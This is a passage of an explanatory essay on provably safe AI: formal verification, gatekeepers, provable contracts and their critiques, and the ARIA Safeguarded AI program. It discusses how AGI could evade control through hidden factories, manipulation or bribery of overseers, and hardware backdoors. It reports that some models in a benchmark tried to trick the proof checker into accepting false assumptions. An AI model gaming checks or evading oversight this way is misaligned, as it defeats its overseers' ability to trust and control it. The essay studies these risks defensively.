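3. Write code that meets the specification.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to check that nothing important is missing. AI can do the rest of the work on the list, except that *Provably safe systems* bars it from writing the proof checker. People therefore need to understand the specification and the checker, but not the code or the proof.

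They considered writing the code and proving it correct to be the hard parts in 2023. People had managed both for seL4, the core of an operating system, but only with enormous effort. Finding a proof is a search through possible strings of symbols, and the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. Suppose a proof is 40 symbols long and there are two choices for each symbol. A blind search would have 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, candidates. If someone can identify a statement that the proof must reach halfway, the task becomes two searches for proofs of 20 symbols:

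2²⁰ + 2²⁰ = 2,097,152 candidates

The single search is 524,288 times as large. The saving depends on finding a good halfway statement, but even 500,000 failed attempts, at about 2.1 million candidates each, would take slightly less work than the single search. Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to be good at suggesting these intermediate goals. Programmers already do something similar when they split a large program into parts and argue that each part works.

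### Why the deployed code would not be a neural network

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful code people finally deploy will generally not be a neural network, because the inner workings of systems such as language models look too messy to verify. They describe this expectation as controversial.

They do not expect this to reduce performance. A neural network has a very large number of adjustable values, and a small change to one makes a small change to the output, so a training program can calculate which way to adjust each value to reduce the error. This does not work for ordinary program text, where changing one character often breaks the whole program. They think this makes neural networks much better at learning, but not necessarily at running what they have learned. That is plausible for a task like sorting but less certain for language, where the network's knowledge may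 not reduce to a program simple enough for anyone to verify.

They suggest two ways to extract what a model has learned. The model could write it down as code, much as a physicist writes equations to express an intuitive sense of how objects fall. But this might take human-level general intelligence, and by then it could be too late to start making AI safe. The alternative is mechanistic interpretability, working out what a trained network computes by examining its internal parts. A second AI with full access to the network would recover its algorithms and rewrite them as verified code.

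They propose measuring progress by training networks on problems with known answers. For instance, researchers could take a network that has learned to sort lists, try to recover its method as a program, and check that program against the short specification for sorting. A program for recognizing dangerous molecules would be much harder to check, because nobody has a comparably short definition of a dangerous molecule.

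### One request to a DNA synthesis machine

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate their proposal with a hypothetical terrorist group that uses AGI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. They would require proofs from the design software, the chips that run it, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones, so the plan would have to get past every check.

For the DNA machine, the paper calls for "a proof of safety". Taken literally, this would require a formal account of what a DNA sequence can do in the human body. Omohundro has since described a simpler rule, under which the machine makes only sequences that a biosafety board has approved and cryptographically signed. Anyone can check the signature, but only the board can produce it.

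Suppose an AI designs a sequence for a laboratory enzyme and sends the machine the design, along with a proof that this exact sequence is on the board's signed list. A secure chip in the machine checks the signature and every step of the proof. If they are valid, it switches on the synthesis equipment. If the proof is missing, contains a faulty step or concerns a different sequence, the equipment stays off, whatever else the AI says.

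An attacker might try to open the machine and bypass the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro would add sensors for changes in temperature, pressure, radiation and so on. If the sensors detected tampering, the chip would erase its secret keys, leaving the machine useless. They acknowledge that attackers could exploit this erasure to disable equipment, and they want networks that keep working when some devices are lost.

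The simpler rule makes the proof easy, but it leaves the board to judge which sequences are dangerous. If the board approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it. A researcher with a harmless new sequence will also have to wait for approval.

### From absolute proofs to bounds on risk

In 2024 Omohundro and 16 other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, described a wider family of methods in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). They define a guaranteed safe system by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, including uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability. A safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

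The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. If neither is available, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of the limit that becomes more accurate with more computation. They want society to decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally through collective deliberation. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution.

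They contrast this with testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. People may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. A world model could include that change, but only if someone thinks of it. The weakness Omohundro identified in 2013 therefore remains, and it can be put as a rough formula:

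P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the world model is right) + P(the world model is wrong)

If the verifier limits the chance of failure under the model to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some important way, the overall chance of failure can only be limited to about 1%, and improving the proof would barely lower that limit.

David Dalrymple, the paper's lead author, ran a British government-funded program on these methods but announced his departure in April 2026. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he now pursues a different approach that draws on moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts.

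In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) recommend preparing for the AI tools of the near future instead of putting great effort into building verified systems with the tools then available. They want libraries of reusable specifications and small demonstration networks to be ready when a serious AI-powered attack makes governments demand secure infrastructure. In their optimistic scenario, which has not happened, a model released in 2025 rewrites existing software in verified form and the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear.

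A commenter on the post objected that proving a voting system correct would do little about AI-designed bioweapons, so the plan was no substitute for pausing AI development. Omohundro answered that modest projects were only the first stage, because nobody could trust more ambitious social contracts without secure hardware to support them. He had signed a public letter calling for a pause, but he expected any pause to be short, and useful only if people spent it working out how to make systems provably safe.

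### Gatekeepers and the 2025 essay

Omohundro now mostly emphasizes gatekeepers, which check what an AI proposes to do before it acts. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof is about the proposed action, not the network. He and Tegmark had already written in 2023 that even inscrutable systems could supply proofs for the actions they recommended. Gatekeepers make it much less urgent to replace the network with readable code, but Tegmark has continued to work on doing so. In *Provably Safe AI* (2025), a talk with the same title as the 2024 post, he presents "vericoding", in which neural networks generate formally verified programs for people to use instead of the networks.

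A gatekeeper avoids having to verify a huge network, but it needs a rule and a proof for every kind of action it controls. This approach suits a DNA machine, which does one thing. An assistant that writes emails, moves money and gives advice would need many more rules, and it is hard to state formally when advice is harmful.

In November 2025 Omohundro applied the idea to law. *Regulating AGI* (2025) argues that liability, which encourages companies to make safe products by letting victims sue them, is workable for current AI but will fail for AGI. A victim has to know whom to sue, but a capable system could erase the records of what it did, and anyone can download an open model, modify it on consumer hardware and use it anonymously. The argument is strongest for open models. When a company runs a closed model on its own servers, the defendant is easier to identify, and liability fails only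 if the system can hide its part in the harm.

Omohundro's partial answer is provenance, a secure record of where a model or piece of content came from and who changed it. He doubts that anyone can police every computer, but social networks, cloud companies and drone makers could refuse models and content that lack such a record. This would make liability work better, but liability applies only after harm has occurred. He proposes provable contracts to prevent the harm.

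He also rejects the common proposal to keep a "human in the loop", a person who approves an AI's decisions. He argues that people think too slowly and take in too little information to supervise an AGI, and that the job would make them targets for manipulation, bribery and blackmail. He wants "Humans-Define-the-Loop" instead, in which people would set the rules in advance and gatekeepers would apply them at machine speed. An untrusted AI in an untrusted country could then do useful work, because it would have to send back a proof with its answer. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, would let companies prove that they had followed the rules while keeping their methods secret.

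This moves the pressure from the people who approve individual actions to those who write the rules. An AGI that could bribe or deceive an operator might do the same to a member of a standards body. But rule-writers would have more time to decide, and a meta-contract could require many of them to agree publicly before any rule changed.

Omohundro expects AI to translate existing manuals and textbooks into formal language, and he reports that the formal version is usually 4 to 10 times as long as the original. A 100-page laboratory safety manual would become 400 to 1,000 pages of formal rules. A proof checker can verify that an action complies with those rules, but someone still has to read them to make sure they mean the same thing as the manual.

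## Whether proof can deliver safety in the physical world

### The completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro titled their 2023 paper *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI*. Their argument for "only" starts from Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every structure described by a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They add that even the largest computers have a finite number of states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful enough AGI may find.

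For a finite system that someone has described completely, they are right, and a small example shows why. Suppose the controller of a DNA synthesis machine has two bits of memory, "approved" and "running". Both start off, and they change only by these rules:

- A valid approval turns "approved" on.
- If "approved" is on, a start command turns "running" on.
- The end of a job turns both off.

The safety property is that the machine never runs without approval. The controller can go from its starting state to "approved but idle", then to "approved and running", and then back to the start. No rule leads to "running but not approved", so the list of reachable states proves the property. The search for reachable states always ends, and if the property were false, it would find a sequence of commands that violates it.

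The list may be too long to check. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible states, so 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A proof can often avoid listing every state. Here it is enough to check that each of the three rules preserves the statement "if running, then approved". This takes three steps however much other memory the controller has, as long as nothing else changes these two bits. But an arbitrary program may have no proof short enough for anyone to find. When a search for a proof fails, the system may be unsafe, its proof may be too long, or the designers may have asked for a stricter property than safety requires.

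Omohundro answers that engineers can design systems to have short proofs, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs. If one part of a system is hard to predict, such as a search for the solution to a puzzle, they can give it a time limit and a safe fallback, then prove that the whole system always responds in time. This works for components designed for verification but does little for a large neural network, so he relies on gatekeepers.

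The theorem also applies only to the rules as written, not to the physical machine. Omohundro himself cites Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain memory cells repeatedly to flip bits in neighboring cells. If an attacker flipped the "running" bit this way, the machine would run without approval. The three-step proof would still be valid, because it assumes that the controller's bits change only by the three rules.

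Tegmark and Omohundro mostly claim that proof is the only path that *guarantees* control, which is close to true by definition if a guarantee means a proof. People fly in aircraft and cross bridges without such a guarantee because they have enough confidence in them. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that this kind of confidence fails against an adversary. Test results are evidence about later use that resembles the tests, but an attacker looks for the rare input that nobody tried, and can also fake evidence. This is a strong reason to prefer proof wherever it is available. But a proof about a physical device also depends on measurements, which connect the device to its formal description. In the physical world, proof can therefore give more confidence than testing alone, sometimes much more, but it is still the same kind of confidence.

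### Models of physical things

Andrew Dickson published a detailed critique of provable safety in 2024, and Omohundro answered him at length. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the landing software would not cause it to fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

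Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict what a new virus would do to a person is to simulate both for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation would also need accurate starting data. A multi-year project at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

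Omohundro argued that if people can't tell whether something is safe, they should not expose the public to it. He said critors had misunderstood his proposal, which was not to use proof to find out which DNA sequences are harmful. Under his rule, a machine makes only signed sequences, so there is no need to simulate a body. But the rule also drops the most attractive part of the 2023 scenario, in which an AI would have to prove its biochemical designs safe for humans.

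He was more ambitious about physics. Following the physicist Sean Carroll, he argued that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary experience, at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. An adversary would need extreme conditions to exploit unknown physics, and designers could calculate the energy needed to create them. A proof also doesn't require a full simulation. For example, a proof that the total energy of a weight on a spring stays constant limits how far the weight can move, without tracking its motion moment by moment.

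Another participant in the discussion objected that engineers do not derive their models from fundamental physics. They use different approximations for optical fiber, friction and semiconductors, and fill the gaps with measurements. Someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. A physicist defended Omohundro on this point, replying that calculations from first principles do reproduce many properties of materials, and that the errors in each approximation are usually well understood. But even the physicist probably agreed with the doubts about formal verification. Omohundro himself describes engineering handbooks as a mixture of equations and tables of measured values, such as the loads at which ball bearings wear out. The basic laws of physics limit what an attacker can do, but knowing them doesn't provide an accurate model of a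 particular lock or motor.

Omohundro's best evidence that such local models can be good enough is the world's five million bridges, many of which have stood for centuries. A proof checker could confirm that an AI's design for a bridge follows the engineers' rules. But those rules work partly because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could look for a design that follows every rule and still has a fatal weakness. Omohundro agreed that present rules would fail against a powerful adversary. He wants new rules, with proofs that cover every action available to a specified class of attackers. Engineers would still have to specify that class correctly.

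Aircraft collision avoidance is a more realistic example of what proof can do for physical systems. In 2015 researchers published a formal verification of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid other planes. They proved properties of a simplified model in which planes respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. They used simulation to examine many of the problems the verification uncovered. Omohundro accepts that for some time engineers will have to combine verified components in unverified ways, though he regards every unverified part as a possible weakness.

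Even with a perfect model, a buyer would still need to know that the machine they have is the one described in the proof. Dickson thinks this would take continuous physical inspection. It is harder still to check a chatbot on someone else's server. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack that adds one hidden capacitor to a chipmaker's design. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a backdoor. They would prevent this by monitoring manufacture and recording each part's history, but the factory's sensors would then need protection too, and they list reliable sensors as an open problem. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research program on formal verification, Ammann also wants more work on how outsiders can tell which system a proof is about.

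### What the specification leaves out

Some requirements are easy to state. One commenter on Dickson's critique, who supports proof-carrying code, gave the example of a program that must never run two motors in opposite directions at the same time. To prove this, an engineer needs a description of the program and the commands it sends to the motors. The proof can cover every possible input, including hostile ones.

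The commenter then imagined trying to prove that a program never harms anything else. In this example, an old database server somewhere on the internet has an undiscovered bug, and a particular series of ordinary requests, each harmless by itself, will trigger it. To prove that the program will never send that series, an engineer would need a description of the server that includes the undiscovered bug, and an equally complete description of every other system the program might reach. The engineer could forbid the program from contacting anything, but then it would be useless.

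Omohundro proposes protecting the server instead of restricting every program that might contact it. If its owners replace it with a server that provably handles all possible requests correctly, it no longer matters whether a program contacting it is malicious. This turns the impossible proof into many feasible ones, and it is the strongest version of his proposal. However, it requires replacing a great deal of old software, and people cannot make verified replacements for everything an AI might damage, such as the human immune system or a voter's judgment.

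Everyday concepts are hard to specify formally, even without an adversary. Another critic asked for a formula that takes the color values of an image and gives the probability that it shows a dog. The best anyone can do is train a neural network on pictures of dogs and use the function it learns, which means trusting the network that the specification was supposed to check. "Helping a terrorist" would be much harder to define than "dog". Omohundro answered that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and that many of them are simple and reusable, such as a ban on reading memory outside a program's own area. Such rules would stop many cyberattacks but not harmful advice from an AI.

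### Can AI supply the proofs?

In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and he thought this would make many safety applications possible. The experts' prediction was right, and if anything too cautious. Scott Aaronson reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that in May 2026 a Google DeepMind team used a system called AlphaProof Nexus to settle nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system wrote all the proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten major open problems. One result concerns how hard it is to approximate the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a regular grid nearest to a given location.

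Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs. He doubted that it would help soon enough with models and specifications, because human experts had already spent decades on them, and he thought such help might require superintelligence. The mathematical results don't show whether he was right about models and specifications, since a conjecture is already stated precisely and needs no measurements.

Software is closer to what Omohundro needs. In *Provably Safe AI*, his November 2025 talk, Tegmark reported that AI's success rate at verifying existing programs had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. For vericoding, where the AI must also write the program, he gave success rates of 82%, 44% and 27% in three languages. The figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote. A typical task is to write a program that adds two binary numbers.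 The specification requires the output to consist of zeros and ones and to equal the sum of the inputs. On most tasks each model had five attempts and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

| Test | What the model receives | What it must write | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification in Dafny | Specification and program | Hints that complete the proof | 89% | 96% |
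| Vericoding in Dafny | Specification | Program and proof | 68% | 82% |
| Vericoding in Rust, with the Verus checker | Specification | Program and proof | 31% | 44% |
| Vericoding in Lean | Specification | Program and proof | 18% | 27% |

The last column gives Tegmark's headline figures. The earlier 68% for verification was a single model's score, so the fair comparison is with 89%, which is still a fast rise. Rust was harder than Dafny partly because its numbers have a fixed size, so a proof must show that they never overflow. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Lean scores were low because models had mostly learned to use it for mathematics. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code, and longer solutions failed more often.

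The same study gives a rare measurement of the specification problem. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from a different language. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the AI had proved something other than what the task's designers intended. Some models also tried to bypass the checker, for instance by inserting a command that makes it accept a false assumption. A script caught these attempts, but a specification that omits something is much harder to catch.

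Later tests show how quickly the proving part is improving. In May 2026 researchers published VeriContest, a set of 946 programming-contest problems in Rust. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from a description for 92% of them, but when given the code and specification, it completed the proof for only 14%. Five months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reported a solution to the benchmark. Unlike real software, contest problems don't depend on other code. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a harder test, in which a model has to repair unfinished proofs inside an existing project without changing the specification. Tegmark's group is attempting something similar in practice by verifying the messaging app Signal.

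### Proofs that depend on unproved assumptions

Provable contracts rely on cryptography, for example to show that a biosafety board really signed a DNA sequence. Most proofs of cryptographic security show that nobody can break a system efficiently if some mathematical problem is hard, but nobody has proved that the problems in common use are hard. Omohundro acknowledges this, noting that cryptographers add the assumption of hardness to their axioms and that if such an assumption turns out to be false, the guarantees that rest on it fail. He would prefer methods that need no such assumptions, but they are less convenient.

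Many systems designed to resist quantum computers rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) describes a 2012 proof by three cryptographers, who claimed very strong guarantees for one family of lattice systems. The proof assumed that certain problems about "ideal" lattices are hard. According to the blog, no expert today would recommend relying on that assumption.

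AI is now testing these assumptions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature system, though it affected no product in use. The paper also describes a new attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack targeted ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the lattice-based standards that NIST, the US standards agency, published in August 2024.

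A new attack on the cryptography could make a provable contract fail without any error in its proof. If an attacker learned to forge the board's signature, a DNA machine would still make only sequences with valid signatures, as its designers had proved, but these could include sequences the board had never signed. Designers can reduce this risk by making the cryptography replaceable, provided they learn of the attack before someone uses it.

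### One infrastructure for everyone

In his exchange with Dickson's readers, Omohundro said he expected the transition to be very difficult, possibly with great loss of life. One reader pointed out that a hostile AGI could avoid verified infrastructure by building its own factories underground or in space. Omohundro called hidden AIs a potentially huge problem. He said his designs for a safe final state require all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and that the period before then is the most dangerous.

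He returned to his 2013 idea of surveillance that provably reports only what is in its specification, now using networks of sensors to find hidden machines. Rival countries might accept these networks because each could check the proof, though he added that he did not yet understand the dynamics very well. But the privacy they offer depends on the specification. A government that could change "a hidden data center" to "a political meeting" would already have a surveillance network in place, and the proof for the new specification would be equally valid.

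The same is true of the rules for chips, robots and laboratories. One critic asked what would stop someone from proving that a plane will fly into any building its owner chooses. Proof makes a machine follow a rule, whether the rule is good or bad. Under a single infrastructure, whoever controls the highest-level rules has power over every device that obeys them, and ordinary forms of resistance, such as officials refusing orders, may disappear. Tegmark and Omohundro recognize part of this danger, warning that technical safety work will not be enough if the first company to build superintelligence captures its government. Their meta-contracts could require a vote before any rule changed. A proof can show that officials followed the voting procedure, but not that the voters were free or well informed.

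A single infrastructure would also need international agreement. The largest public effort in this area is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple launched it partly to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. Ammann, who now directs the program, thinks a timely international consensus has become less likely and has shifted the program's aim to making society more resilient.

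AI progress also changed the plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that it no longer made sense to develop specialized ones. The program canceled that £18 million strand and moved the money into open-source tools that AI agents can use to write formal models and proofs. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the work is to help people examine them.

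ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program now concentrates on cybersecurity, where there is a good precedent for verified software. About a decade ago, an American military research project built a helicopter's software around verified components such as seL4, and those components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. According to its web page as of December 2026, ARIA invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs and clearly stated assumptions. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group tries to break each system they verify. The program is due to end in late 2027.
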